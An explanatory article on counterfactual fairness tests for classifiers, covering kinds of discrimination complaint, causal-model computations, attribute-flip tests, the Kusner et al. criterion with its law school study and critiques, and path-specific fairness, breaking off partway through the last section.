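# Counterfactual fairness tests and the complaints they can and cannot tell apart

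## What a counterfactual complaint says and how it is checked

Counterfactual fairness tests check whether a decision about a person would have gone differently had that person belonged to another group. Most apply to classifiers, rules that sort people into categories that someone then uses to make decisions. Computers often learn these rules from records of past cases. Banks use classifiers to identify applicants likely to repay a loan, and some American courts use them to estimate which defendants will reoffend.

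Suppose a bank's classifier marks an applicant as likely to default, and the bank turns her down. She makes a counterfactual complaint if she says, "If I had belonged to the other group, the bank would have accepted me." The group is usually defined by race, sex or religion. These are protected attributes, meaning characteristics on which it is presumptively wrong to base unfavourable treatment.

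The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which compare one person's treatment with another's, from complaints that a person got less than she was due, regardless of how others were treated. If the bank had confused the applicant's file with a stranger's, she could object without mentioning any group. Her actual complaint is comparative, but it is unusual because she compares her treatment with how she herself would have been treated had she belonged to a different group.

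How much the complaint matters depends first on whether it is true. If it is, it then depends on what else about the complainant would have been different had she been in the other group, and above all on whether the underlying fact would have been different. The underlying fact is the true state that the classifier is meant to detect or predict, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a defendant is guilty.

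### Four kinds of complaint

Some counterfactual complaints are false. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) discusses an example from Robert Long's *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). A professor grades two sections of a course by the same criteria, and one section happens to have more excellent papers. The criteria are fallible, so mistakes fall unevenly across the two sections. But a student who blames her grade on her section is wrong, because the same paper would have earned the same grade in the other section.

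The point also applies to groups less trivial than the sections. Di Bello and colleagues illustrate this with an example about religion, adapted from the philosopher Fabian Beigang. A court treats youth as evidence of guilt in violent crimes, and in one county the Muslims are on average younger than the Christians, so innocent Muslims there are wrongly convicted more often. Yet a young Muslim defendant would have been just as young if he had been Christian, and the court would still have convicted him. He may have a good complaint about his age, but his complaint about his religion is false.

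Other complaints, known here as changed-fact complaints, are true only because the underlying fact would have changed too. Suppose a court convicts a burglar on the evidence of his footprints. Suppose also that discrimination has lowered incomes in his racial group and that low income makes crime more likely. He can then truthfully say that he would have been less likely to be convicted had he been white. Di Bello and colleagues hold that this gives him no complaint against the court, since in the world where the court acquits him, he probably did not commit the burglary. They consider the trial fair and the discrimination a wrong that politics should correct.

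An unchanged-fact complaint is true even though the underlying fact would have stayed the same. Di Bello and colleagues imagine witnesses who always testify accurately but will testify only against Black defendants. A white defendant who did the same thing goes free because nobody comes forward. Unchanged-fact complaints are the least disputed of the four kinds, and the kind most people have in mind when they talk about discrimination.

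Other complaints are true because past injustice changed the person's qualifications. Di Bello and colleagues describe an innocent minority defendant whom a court convicts partly because he grew up poor and saw violence as a child, both of which predict crime. Discrimination in hiring and neglect of minority neighbourhoods made such a childhood more likely for him. The court treats a white defendant with the same childhood the same way, but had this defendant been white, he would probably have had a different childhood. One could reply that the bias lies in society, not in the court. Di Bello and colleagues find this somewhat plausible, because it is unclear to whom the defendant should address his complaint, but they answer that people who design systems with lasting effects on others' lives ought to take the wider society into account.

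Past-injustice complaints overlap with the other true ones, and much of the disagreement in the field comes from this overlap. The innocent defendant did nothing in either world, so injustice changed only the evidence against him. The burglar's case is harder. Injustice helped to make him guilty, so his complaint is both a changed-fact complaint and a past-injustice complaint. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a parallel case in lending, in which prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one group, who then default because they have no work. On the paper's criterion, even a bank that predicted every default perfectly would decide unfairly, because group membership is among the causes of the defaults. Di Bello and colleagues, who confine their argument to trials, reach the opposite conclusion about facts that injustice has shaped, provided the evidence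 of those facts is unbiased.

A person who dismisses a counterfactual complaint as illegitimate may mean that it is false, as with the course sections, or that it is true but gives no reason to call the decision unfair, as Di Bello and colleagues think of the burglar's complaint. Evidence about how the group affects the decision can test the first charge but cannot settle the second, which is a moral claim about what a court or a bank owes the people it judges. The main views of fairness differ mostly over changed-fact and past-injustice complaints. Kusner and colleagues give weight to every true complaint, whatever made it true, while classification parity compares error rates between groups without regard to what would have happened to any individual.

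Sorting complaints this way relies on the underlying fact, but datasets usually contain only a recorded label that stands in for it. For reoffending the label is usually rearrest, and Kusner and colleagues point out that a person with no arrest on file may have committed a crime without getting caught. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical parallel in which patients with poor access to care have undiagnosed illnesses, so their records make them look healthier than they are. A biased label can make one complaint look like another. Suppose a man would have behaved the same in any group, but the police would not have arrested him had he been white. His recorded "reoffending" disappears when his race changes, so he seems to have a changed-fact complaint even though his conduct would not have changed.

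Predictions are also hard to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts a phone that checks whether its owner is holding it, and is right or wrong at that moment, with a score that estimates future crime. If seven in ten people with a given score go on to reoffend, the score may be accurate even though a particular person with that score never reoffends. Predictions in lending are even harder to check, because an applicant whom the bank refuses never gets the chance to repay.

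### Computing the counterfactual

Nobody can rerun the applicant's life with a different group membership, so the usual substitute is a model of how her group, her circumstances and the decision are connected. The simplest form is a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. A variable on a path from the group to the decision is called a mediator. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, members of one race are more likely to drive red cars, and an insurer charges more for red cars, so car colour is a mediator between race and premium.

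A graph shows which variables affect which, and a structural causal model adds by how much. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) defines the model as having three parts: observed variables, unobserved background variables, and an equation for each observed variable that gives its value from its direct causes and the background variables. The background variables stand for everything else about a particular person at a particular time, and they make it possible to speak of the same person in another group.

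Given such a model, the computation takes three steps, which go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Infer the background variables from what is known about the person. (Pearl's name for this step is abduction.)
2. Replace the person's actual group with the other one, and leave the background variables as they are.
3. Recompute every variable downstream of the group, including the decision.

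A small example shows the steps at work. Applicants sit a test, and anyone who scores 70 or more passes. Write the group as 0 or 1, and suppose that the structural equation for the score is

score = ability + 10 × group.

Ability is a background variable that group does not affect. An applicant from group 0 fails with a score of 65, which means her ability must be 65. If she had been in group 1 with the same ability, she would have scored 75 and passed, so her complaint is true.

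It is less obvious what kind of complaint she has. The examiners may simply give ten extra points to members of group 1. If the test is meant to find people with high ability, then the relevant fact, her ability, is the same in both worlds, and she has an unchanged-fact complaint. Or group 1 may have gone to better schools and really know ten points' worth more of the material. If the job needs that knowledge, the relevant fact would have been different, and if the schools were unequal because of past discrimination, she has a past-injustice complaint as well. The equation is the same in each case, so someone has to supply the meaning of the ten points from outside the model.

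Her score revealed her ability exactly, but real observations usually fit several histories, so the answer is a probability. In Kusner and colleagues' lending example, a person gets a job if she is qualified and either the employer is unprejudiced or she is outside the group that prejudiced employers reject. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, half of all employers are prejudiced, and the two are unrelated. The four combinations of qualification and prejudice are then equally common. If a member of the rejected group is unemployed, we can rule out the combination of a qualified applicant and an unprejudiced employer. She is qualified in only one of the remaining three, so the probability that she would have had a job in the other group is one third. If the bank lends to everyone with a job and to nobody without one, her complaint against the bank is true with the same probability.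 Someone who skipped the first step would have answered one half, the employment rate of the other group. That figure is right for an unknown member of the population but too high for her, because her unemployment is some evidence that she was not qualified.

Auditors can run the same computation over a whole dataset. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to count the decisions that switch when the auditor changes everyone's group and recomputes the rest. The positive switch rate is the share of people with an unfavourable result who would have had a favourable one. If the rate is 20 percent and the model is right, one refused applicant in five has a true complaint. The rate includes these applicants whether or not their underlying fact would also have changed.

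The condition that the model is right is hard to verify. Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that equations with unobserved variables generally cannot be tested against data without further assumptions that are themselves untestable. They argue that the equations are still worth writing down because this exposes the assumptions to criticism.

### Changing one entry

An easier test, called an attribute-flip test, needs no causal model. The auditor changes the group recorded in a person's file, or a name that signals the group, leaves everything else the same, and runs the classifier again. This test is easy to mistake for a full counterfactual, but the two give different results in the example above. If the auditor flips the applicant's group from 0 to 1 and keeps her score at 65, she still fails, because the pass rule uses only the score. The test therefore shows no effect of group, even though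 her group lowered her score by ten points and caused her to fail.

The flip in effect compares her with a different, weaker candidate, because a member of group 1 who scores 65 has an ability of 55. Loftus and colleagues point out that if the group affects a feature, no individual would keep the same value of that feature when their group changed. Holding it fixed therefore compares different people who happen to share a value. The full computation instead compares, in the words of Kusner and colleagues, "the same individual with a different version of him/herself". The two tests give the same result when the group affects none of the other features. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that ignoring the connections between features reduces the counterfactual question to a change in one entry.

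Flips can also raise false alarms. *FairLay-ML* (2024), which presents a tool for finding unfairness in software, gives an example in which a classifier uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One record describes a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whose relationship status is "Husband". Changing his sex to female moves the prediction from above $50,000 to below it, but the altered record then describes a female husband. When "Husband" is also changed to "Wife", the prediction goes back above $50,000. The tool leaves the user to judge which other entries should change. Students who tried it could alter up to seven features, and some thought that changing the country of origin produced a person too unlike the original.

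The problem is no smaller with race, though it is harder to see in the record. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, observes that a record with a new race and the old zip code may describe a combination that rarely or never occurs in the real population. It proposes matching each applicant with a real person from the other group whose finances are similar. This avoids unrealistic combinations, but the paper does not claim that the matched person is what the applicant would have been. If past injustice lowered an applicant's income, matching on income hides the difference she is complaining about.

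The flip is still a good way to find out whether a classifier directly uses the group entry, given everything else in the file, and many unchanged-fact complaints are about exactly that.

### Leaving the group out

Deleting group membership from the inputs does not always stop it from affecting decisions. Under what Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness, an algorithm counts as fair so long as it does not explicitly use the protected attribute. The pass mark of 70 meets this condition because the rule does not use group membership, but the group-0 applicant's complaint against it is still true.

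Another rule does use group membership. It subtracts ten points from the score of anyone in group 1 and passes everyone who then has 60 or more, which amounts to a threshold on ability. The same applicant, with her score of 65, fares as follows.

| Rule | Actual result | Flip the group, keep the score at 65 | Change the group, recompute the score to 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if score is at least 70 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
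| Subtract 10 for group 1, then pass if at least 60 | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The rule that ignores the group passes the flip test but fails the full counterfactual test, and the rule that uses the group does the reverse. Banning the use of the group entry would forbid the second rule, although only that rule treats her the same in both worlds.

Kusner and colleagues' red car example illustrates the same thing with a learned rule. In it, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer who omits race and prices by colour alone overcharges them for their preference, which introduces unfairness into a world that had none. An insurer who knows both colour and race can discount the part of the preference that comes from race and use the rest as information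 about aggression. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a linear model, predicting from race and colour together is equivalent to predicting from aggression itself.

Deletion also tends to be incomplete. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists zip codes, surnames and occupations among the ostensibly neutral features that can carry the same information as the protected attribute. Such a feature is called a proxy, and several features can together act as a proxy even when each is harmless alone. Ceccon and colleagues measured how much proxies matter by damaging the training data in seven datasets in controlled ways and testing the resulting classifiers on undamaged data. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group, up to all of them. In others they changed favourable labels in that group to unfavourable ones, and they made the group easier or harder to guess from the remaining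 features. Removing members did less harm than researchers commonly assume. Proxies combined with biased labels could do far more harm, because a classifier can reproduce a bias in the labels only if it can tell the groups apart, which proxies allow it to do.

The best-known dispute in the field concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It bases its scores on a questionnaire, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia race is not among its inputs. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Leaving race out had not prevented this gap, but the gap does not prove that any particular Black defendant would have received a lower score had he been white. Error rates can also differ between two sections of a course when the professor grades every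 paper by the same standard.

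## The view that any effect of group membership is unfair

In 2017 Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed a test of fairness called counterfactual fairness. Unlike a comparison of error rates, it applies to each person separately. On their view, a prediction about someone is unfair if it would have been different had she belonged to another group, no matter how her group affected it.

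### The definition

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. The symbols mean the following:

- A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual group, and a′ is another group.
- X is everything else in her file, and x is what the file actually contains.
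- U stands for her background variables, which stay fixed when her group changes.
- Ŷ is the prediction, and y is a value it can take, such as "will repay".
- The subscript A←a′ means that we set her group to a′ in the structural equations and recompute everything downstream.
- P( … | X = x, A = a) is a probability given her file and her actual group.

The information after the vertical bar, which includes her actual group, is the same on both sides and is used only to infer her background variables. The left side then gives the prediction for her as she is, and the right side the prediction for her in the other group. The exam applicant from group 0 scored 65 when the pass mark was 70, and would have scored 75 in the other group. Her probability of passing is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the pass rule is not counterfactually fair. For the unemployed loan applicant, who had one chance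 in three of a job in the other group, the two sides are 0 and one third. The bank fails the criterion in her case, although nobody can say whether her own complaint is true. The equation also fails when someone would have done worse in the other group, so it rules out advantages as well as disadvantages.

The equation does not include Y, the underlying fact that Ŷ predicts, so a predictor can be counterfactually fair and useless. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, remarks that a coin flip would qualify. He describes the criterion as a filter on the information a predictor may use, which leaves designers free to make the best prediction they can from the information that remains.

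The coin also shows why the definition compares probabilities. Suppose a bank tosses a coin for each applicant, and the toss in the world where an applicant's group was different is independent of the toss in the actual world. She might lose in one world and win in the other, though her chance of winning is 50% in both. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter definition that requires the two predictions to agree with certainty. They rejected it partly because it is unclear whether such independent randomness is unfair. The two definitions coincide when the prediction contains no randomness beyond the uncertainty about U.

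Software developers sometimes use the term "counterfactual fairness" more loosely. Google's *Fairness*, a page of guidance for developers, describes it as comparing predictions for similar individuals who differ only in a sensitive attribute, which is closer to an attribute-flip test.

### Why equal averages are not enough

A weaker requirement would be that group membership makes no difference on average: P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a′)), where do(A = a) means that we assign everyone to group a. This requirement is attractive because it does not depend on how a person's result in one group relates to the result the same person would have had in the other, which nobody can observe.

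Loftus and colleagues explain what it misses with a small model, which we can describe as a bank with two loan officers. One officer refuses all women and accepts all men, and the other does the reverse. Each applicant is equally likely to get either officer.

| Officer | Applicant is a woman | Applicant is a man |
|---|---|---|
| First officer | Refused | Accepted |
| Second officer | Accepted | Refused |
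| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% |

Sex has no average effect on acceptance, yet every refused applicant can truthfully say that the bank would have accepted them had they been of the other sex. Kusner and colleagues argue that society should not settle for a guarantee that permits this. They call the reply that effects rarely cancel out so completely in practice "a counterfactual claim in disguise", since it concerns what would have happened to individuals.

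Comparing only people with identical files has the same flaw as the attribute-flip test. A rule based on ability alone would treat two applicants with the same exam score differently if they came from different groups, and on this view that would be right.

### The red cars in numbers

Kusner and colleagues write their insurance example as two equations, in which X is a driver's taste for red cars, A her race, U her aggression and Y her accident costs:

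X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

Suppose A is a driver's group and U is whether the driver is aggressive, each coded as 0 or 1. Half of the drivers belong to each group, and half of each group are aggressive. Let a driver's taste for red be X = A + U and the driver's yearly cost be Y = 100U dollars. An insurer who observes only X has to charge each driver the average cost of drivers with the same X.

| Driver | Taste for red | Expected cost | Price from colour alone | Price from colour and race |
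|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, group 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Aggressive, group 0 | 1 | $100 | $50 | $100 |
| Calm, group 1 | 1 | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| Aggressive, group 1 | 2 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

When the insurer ignores race, the calm driver in group 1 pays $50, but she would have paid nothing in group 0. The insurer cannot distinguish her from an aggressive driver in group 0, who gets a $50 discount at her expense.

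Kusner and colleagues prove that this happens in any linear model of this shape. Ordinary regression on colour alone multiplies X by

λ = βγ·var(U) / (α²·var(A) + β²·var(U)),

where var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies. Moving a driver from group 0 to group 1 changes her price by λα, which is zero only if one of the coefficients is zero. Regression on colour and race together gives a price of (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which simplifies to γU. In the example the price is 100X − 100A. Changing a driver's race adds $100 through her taste for red and takes $100 off through the second term, so her price stays the same.

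This works because race has no effect on accidents. Now suppose the city has neglected the roads where members of group 1 live, which adds $30 a year to their costs, so that Y = 100U + 30A. The same regression now gives 100X − 70A, which equals 100U + 30A. It predicts every driver's costs exactly, but it is no longer counterfactually fair, because members of group 1 pay for the bad roads. Kusner and colleagues describe a similar failure when a university predicts graduates' success and discrimination affects both their grades and their later careers.

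To satisfy the criterion, the insurer has to set prices based on aggression alone. The most accurate prices are then $15 for calm drivers and $115 for aggressive drivers. Drivers in group 0 pay $15 more than they cost the insurer, and drivers in group 1 pay $15 less. The roads are as dangerous as before, but both groups now share the cost of that danger.

### What a fair predictor may use

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that group membership does not affect, directly or indirectly. These variables keep their values when we change a person's group and recompute, so anything calculated from them stays the same too. Group membership does not affect the background variables either, so a predictor may also use them if someone can infer them.

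This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Some philosophical critics state it as "if and only if", which would mean that a fair predictor may never use a variable that group membership affects. Kusner and colleagues explicitly allow such variables as long as the overall effect of the group disappears, though they add that this will not happen in general. Suppose belonging to group 0 lowers a student's scores in mathematics and languages by ten points each. A college that places students by the difference between their two scores uses only affected variables, but the two losses cancel, so each student's placement would be the same in either group.

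More often the designer has to remove the effect deliberately. Subtracting ten points from group 1's exam scores, for instance, leaves a residual, the part of the score that group membership does not explain. A predictor can also use both a person's actual score and the score she would have got in the other group. Silva uses this method to answer an objection from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic. They imagine a law school applicant whose disability halves the time she can study, and they worry that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat her as an average applicant without the disability. Silva compares her with a non-disabled applicant who has the same grades. She would have done at least as well without her disability, and he would have done no better with it. A prediction that rises with both the actual and the counterfactual grade therefore ranks her at least as high as him.

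The difference between "if" and "if and only if" matters in practice because designers who discard every affected variable may have very little left to use. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) notes that group membership affects all or most of the features in some of Kusner and colleagues' examples. It also warns that several methods that keep all the features are not guaranteed to satisfy the criterion.

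Kusner and colleagues' general procedure keeps the information in affected features without using them directly:

1. For each person in the training data, draw several sets of background values that fit her file, according to the causal model.
2. Train a predictor of the outcome on those values and on any features that group membership does not affect.
3. For a new applicant, average the predictions over the background values that her file makes likely.

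The procedure leaves a loophole because changing a person's group membership in the model does not change the causes of that membership. For example, a mother's race helps determine her child's race, so a predictor that penalised applicants for their mothers' race could pass. Kusner and colleagues respond that the problem is the list of protected attributes, which should normally include the mother's race too. Silva has since clarified that the definition does not require this, and holds that choosing what to protect is a value judgement that no automated procedure should make.

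### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues demonstrated the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The records gave each student's race, sex, college grades, score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and average grade in the first year of law school. The task was to predict the first-year grade from the rest. They fitted the predictors to 80 percent of the data and tested them on the other 20 percent.

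The researchers believed that race and sex affected college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades, so a fair predictor could not use any observed feature without adjustment. They therefore built two causal models. In the first, a background variable called knowledge influences all three measures, as do race and sex. The researchers estimated each student's knowledge from the data and used it to predict the first-year grade, calling this predictor Fair K.

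The second model treats each academic measure as the sum of an effect of race, an effect of sex and a remainder independent of both, without specifying the background variables. The researchers predicted college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, then used the residuals to predict first-year grades. This method, Fair Add, relied on somewhat stronger assumptions than Fair K.

The comparison predictors were a "full" one, trained on every variable in the file, and an "unaware" one, trained on every variable except race and sex. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical distance between predicted and actual grades and gives large misses more weight.

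| Predictor | Information used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of college grades and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add's error was about 5 percent higher than the full predictor's, and Fair K's was about 6 percent higher. These results come from simple statistical models in a 2017 demonstration, so we can't use them to estimate how much accuracy a current system would lose by being fair. The researchers also measured accuracy against first-year grades that they themselves considered biased. If race lowers a student's first-year grade, a predictor that leaves out this effect, as its designers intended, will look less accurate.

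Kusner and colleagues then tested whether the full and unaware predictors were counterfactually fair. They assumed the knowledge model was true, generated artificial students from it, changed those students' race or sex, and compared the predictions before and after. They swapped Black and white, Asian and white, Mexican and white, and female and male. The full predictor's results shifted for every racial swap but hardly at all for sex. The unaware predictor's results followed a similar pattern, with smaller shifts. Sex made little difference because it had almost no effect on college grades or LSAT scores in the fitted model.

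The check could not test whether the knowledge model was correct, because it assumed that the model was. Kusner and colleagues defend this as normal practice, since researchers usually test causal methods on simulated data where they know the truth. But the assumption matters a great deal here, because the model defines knowledge as independent of race. Under that definition, every average racial difference in grades and LSAT scores must come from something other than knowledge. If students from worse schools really had learned less by the time they applied, and race affected which schools they went to, Fair K would remove that difference along with any bias in the exam. The model's knowledge variable would then be closer to what each student would have known had race made no difference to her education.

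### The case for ignoring real differences

An insurer that ignores the $30 of extra accident costs, or a law school that ignores gaps in what applicants have learned, is disregarding a real difference. Loftus and colleagues defend ignoring such differences by appealing to the intuition that people should not fare differently because of factors outside their control. They cite studies of public attitudes in which most participants preferred redistribution that made outcomes fairer, depending on how much control people had over those outcomes. People don't choose their race or birthplace, so Loftus and colleagues conclude that institutions should reduce or eliminate the influence of such factors on their decisions.

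The argument is strongest when someone else's wrongdoing caused the disadvantage. If a bank refuses a loan to a qualified woman because prejudiced employers have left her without an income, their prejudice harms her a second time. Her complaint stands even if the bank's forecast is accurate, since the accuracy is only evidence that the prejudice did real damage. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) notes that designers can choose predictions that do not depend on group membership, even when an unfair world makes the outcome depend on it.

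Kusner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the COMPAS dispute. Northpointe, which made the tool, answered ProPublica's charge of unequal error rates by pointing out that its predictions were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Later proofs showed that an imperfect predictor generally cannot equalise both error rates and reliability when the groups reoffend at different rates. Kusner and colleagues reply that if race is a cause of the recorded outcome, neither measure is a good target, because both judge predictions against that outcome. They would have designers predict only the part of the outcome that race did not cause. If the causal model is right, the conflict does not arise for that part.

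Silva raises a serious objection to his own view. A fair prediction does not change the applicant's actual prospects. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced may get the loan, fail anyway and end up in debt. A student whose schools prepared her poorly may be admitted and then drop out after spending time and money she could have used better elsewhere. A bank or university that refuses such people might sincerely claim to be protecting them.

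Silva answers that institutions should not be fatalistic, because a higher risk of failure does not mean a person is bound to fail. He adds that refusal looks kind only because the applicant would bear most of the consequences of failure. Governments or charities could share the cost of defaults, for example, and universities could make it easy for struggling students to transfer to a programme that suits them better. He would also let a bank use ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases. But if group membership pushed an applicant's predicted risk over the limit, she would again be refused the loan because of her group.

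The reply shows that she should not bear the whole burden of her disadvantage, but it leaves open who else should. In the insurance example the other drivers pay, though they did not neglect the roads either. Kusner and colleagues admit that it may sound unfair to make banks lend at rates that do not match borrowers' chances of success. They hope fair lending will lead to more successful businesses in the disadvantaged group and so weaken the prejudice, but they offer this as a possibility for economists to study and give no estimate. The argument from control also extends beyond protected groups. A white applicant who grew up poor did not choose his childhood either, yet the criterion does nothing for him unless someone makes childhood poverty a protected attribute.

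Another defence, in Castro's *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), draws on John Broome's view that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When several patients need the same kidney equally, a hospital can hold a lottery. Castro argues that the lottery can still be fair if the laws of physics settle the result in advance, so that every patient's real chance of winning is either zero or one, provided that nobody who lost would have won by having friends at the hospital. Friendship gives no one a claim to a kidney, so it should make no difference to the result. He says the same of race in cases where it gives no one a claim to the good being distributed.

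This defence supports the criterion most clearly when group membership changes the decision without changing what anyone is owed. Castro allows for cases in which a protected attribute affects people's claims, and Broome's theory does not settle which cases those are. If a loan is owed to those who will repay, the applicant's group membership may have changed her claim by leaving her without a job. The argument from control still applies to her, but the analogy with the kidney lottery is much weaker.

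### Which complaints the criterion upholds

Every true complaint describes a difference between the two sides of the counterfactual fairness equation, so the criterion supports true complaints whether they are unchanged-fact, changed-fact or past-injustice complaints. It does not support false complaints, because the two sides are then equal.

In the insurance example, the criterion treats two charges alike even though the reasons for them differ. Under colour-only pricing, the calm driver in group 1 pays $50 more than she would have paid in group 0, although she would have caused no accidents in either group, so she has an unchanged-fact complaint. In the version with neglected roads, a fully accurate insurer charges her an extra $30 because she is more likely to have an accident where she lives. That gives her a changed-fact complaint and, since the neglect was unjust, a past-injustice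 complaint as well. In both versions her price would have been lower in the other group, which is all the criterion tests. It cannot distinguish the two charges because its equation does not include her actual accident costs.

For the same reason, a decision can violate the criterion even if nobody has done anything wrong. In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) imagines a transport department that tests people's driving and refuses licences to those whose results predict many accidents. Severe visual impairment is a disability, and therefore a protected attribute, and it makes people drive worse. An applicant who fails because of her impairment would have passed without it, so the department's predictions are not counterfactually fair. Yet it seems fair to refuse her a licence. Beigang concludes that the criterion forbids every difference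 in treatment that a protected attribute explains, and cannot separate wrongful differences from permissible ones. A Spanish test for a job that requires Spanish raises the same problem.

Defenders could answer that the department should not treat visual impairment as a protected attribute in licensing, since the definition leaves that choice to the people who apply it. This would permit the driving test, but the criterion would no longer protect a visually impaired applicant who drives well but whom a prejudiced examiner fails. The department would have to distinguish between the routes by which the impairment affects the result in order to allow the effect of poor sight on driving and forbid the effect of the examiner's prejudice. Kusner and colleagues suggest in their supplement that some routes might be acceptable, and Silva insists that their criterion was never meant to exclude such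 variations.

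## The view that only some causal routes are unfair

A company is hiring interns who must speak fluent Spanish, and it gives every applicant a Spanish exam. All the applicants had to study a language at school and could have chosen Spanish. Many of the Hispanic applicants speak it at home and would pass without the course. An applicant who is not Hispanic chose French and fails the exam. She complains that she would have passed if she had been Hispanic, because she would probably have grown up speaking Spanish.

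Her complaint is probably true, so the exam violates counterfactual fairness. Yet the requirement seems fair. The job needs Spanish, she had the chance to learn it, and in the world where she passes the exam she also speaks Spanish. She has a changed-fact complaint with no obvious past injustice behind it.

A defender of the strict criterion could reply that the applicants had the same course but not the same opportunity. The Hispanic applicants knew Spanish without having to study it and could use the course to learn French as well. Nobody chooses the language their parents speak, so the argument from control applies here as much as it does to inherited poverty. This reply is consistent but demanding, because the company would have to hire on some trait that ethnicity does not affect, such as diligence, and then teach Spanish to the interns who don't speak it. That might be reasonable for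 a summer job in an office, but not for an interpreter in an emergency ward. The reply also goes beyond the stated purpose of Kusner and colleagues' method, which is to compensate for social biases, since it is hard to say which bias the company would be compensating for.

Defenders can instead concede that the Spanish exam is fair. That leads to a different criterion, which forbids group membership from affecting a decision through some causal routes but allows it through others.

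### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Suppose that the company has offices in several towns and that a recruiter rates the applicants. Ethnicity and hiring could then be connected in three ways:

- Direct: ethnicity → decision. The recruiter is prejudiced against Hispanic applicants.
- Indirect: ethnicity → fluency → decision. Hispanic applicants more often speak Spanish, and the recruiter rewards it.
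- Spurious: ethnicity ← home town → decision. Towns near the border have more Hispanic residents and also more vacancies.

The spurious connection can make hiring rates differ, but changing an applicant's ethnicity would not move her to another town. A complaint based only on this connection is false, like that of the student who blamed her grade on her section of the course. Plečko and Bareinboim stress in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) that statistical measures alone cannot tell such mechanisms apart, however much data there is. Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on the graph. If the recruiter really objects to an accent and the graph omits accent as a mediator, the effect of ethnicity through accent will look direct.

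To separate the direct effect from the indirect one, we have to imagine a person whose group changes in one respect and not in another. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, write Y(a, M(a′)) for the outcome a person would have in group a if the mediator M kept the value it would have had in group a′. (Y here is the decision, not the underlying fact.) For a move from a′ to a, the effects are the averages of these differences:

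- Direct effect: Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)
- Indirect effect: Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Together they add up to the total effect, Y(a) − Y(a′).

Suppose the recruiter gives every applicant 50 points, adds 30 for fluent Spanish, takes off 10 for being Hispanic, and hires anyone with at least 75. Ana is Hispanic and learned Spanish at home. She would not have learned it otherwise.

| How the recruiter treats Ana | Ana's Spanish | Rating | Result |
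|---|---|---|---|
| As Hispanic | Fluent | 70 | Refused |
| As not Hispanic | None | 50 | Refused |
| As not Hispanic | Fluent | 80 | Hired |

The first row is what happened, and the second is the full counterfactual. Moving Ana out of her group has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −30, so she would have scored 20 points lower overall. She cannot truthfully say that the company would have hired her if she had not been Hispanic, and the decision satisfies the strict criterion. But she would have been hired if the recruiter had not been prejudiced. Separating the routes can therefore uphold a complaint that the strict criterion misses because the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, as well as dismiss complaints like the French student's.

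The third row may look odd, since nobody grows up in two families at once. Nabi and Shpitser offer an analogy with smoking, which exposes people to both smoke and nicotine. A nicotine patch delivers nicotine without smoke, so it makes sense to ask what each does separately. In hiring, researchers have sent employers identical résumés under different names, which changes how an employer sees an applicant but not her qualifications.

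### A criterion for chosen routes

Let π be the set of routes that someone has judged unfair, and let π̄ be all the others. In notation adapted from *PC-Fairness* (2019), a predictor is path-specifically fair to a person if

P(Ŷ_{a′|π, a|π̄}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. The right side is the prediction for her as she is. On the left, her group changes from a to a′ along the unfair routes only.

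*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes how to compute the mixed case in two passes. For one person, they work like this:

1. Draw background variables that fit her file, and compute every other variable with her actual group.
2. Change her group and recompute each variable. Use the new values of its causes where the connection lies on an unfair route, and the values from the first pass everywhere else.

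If only the direct route is unfair, Ana's first pass gives fluent Spanish and a rating of 70. In the second pass, the recruiter responds to her changed ethnicity while her fluency stays the same, so her rating is 80.

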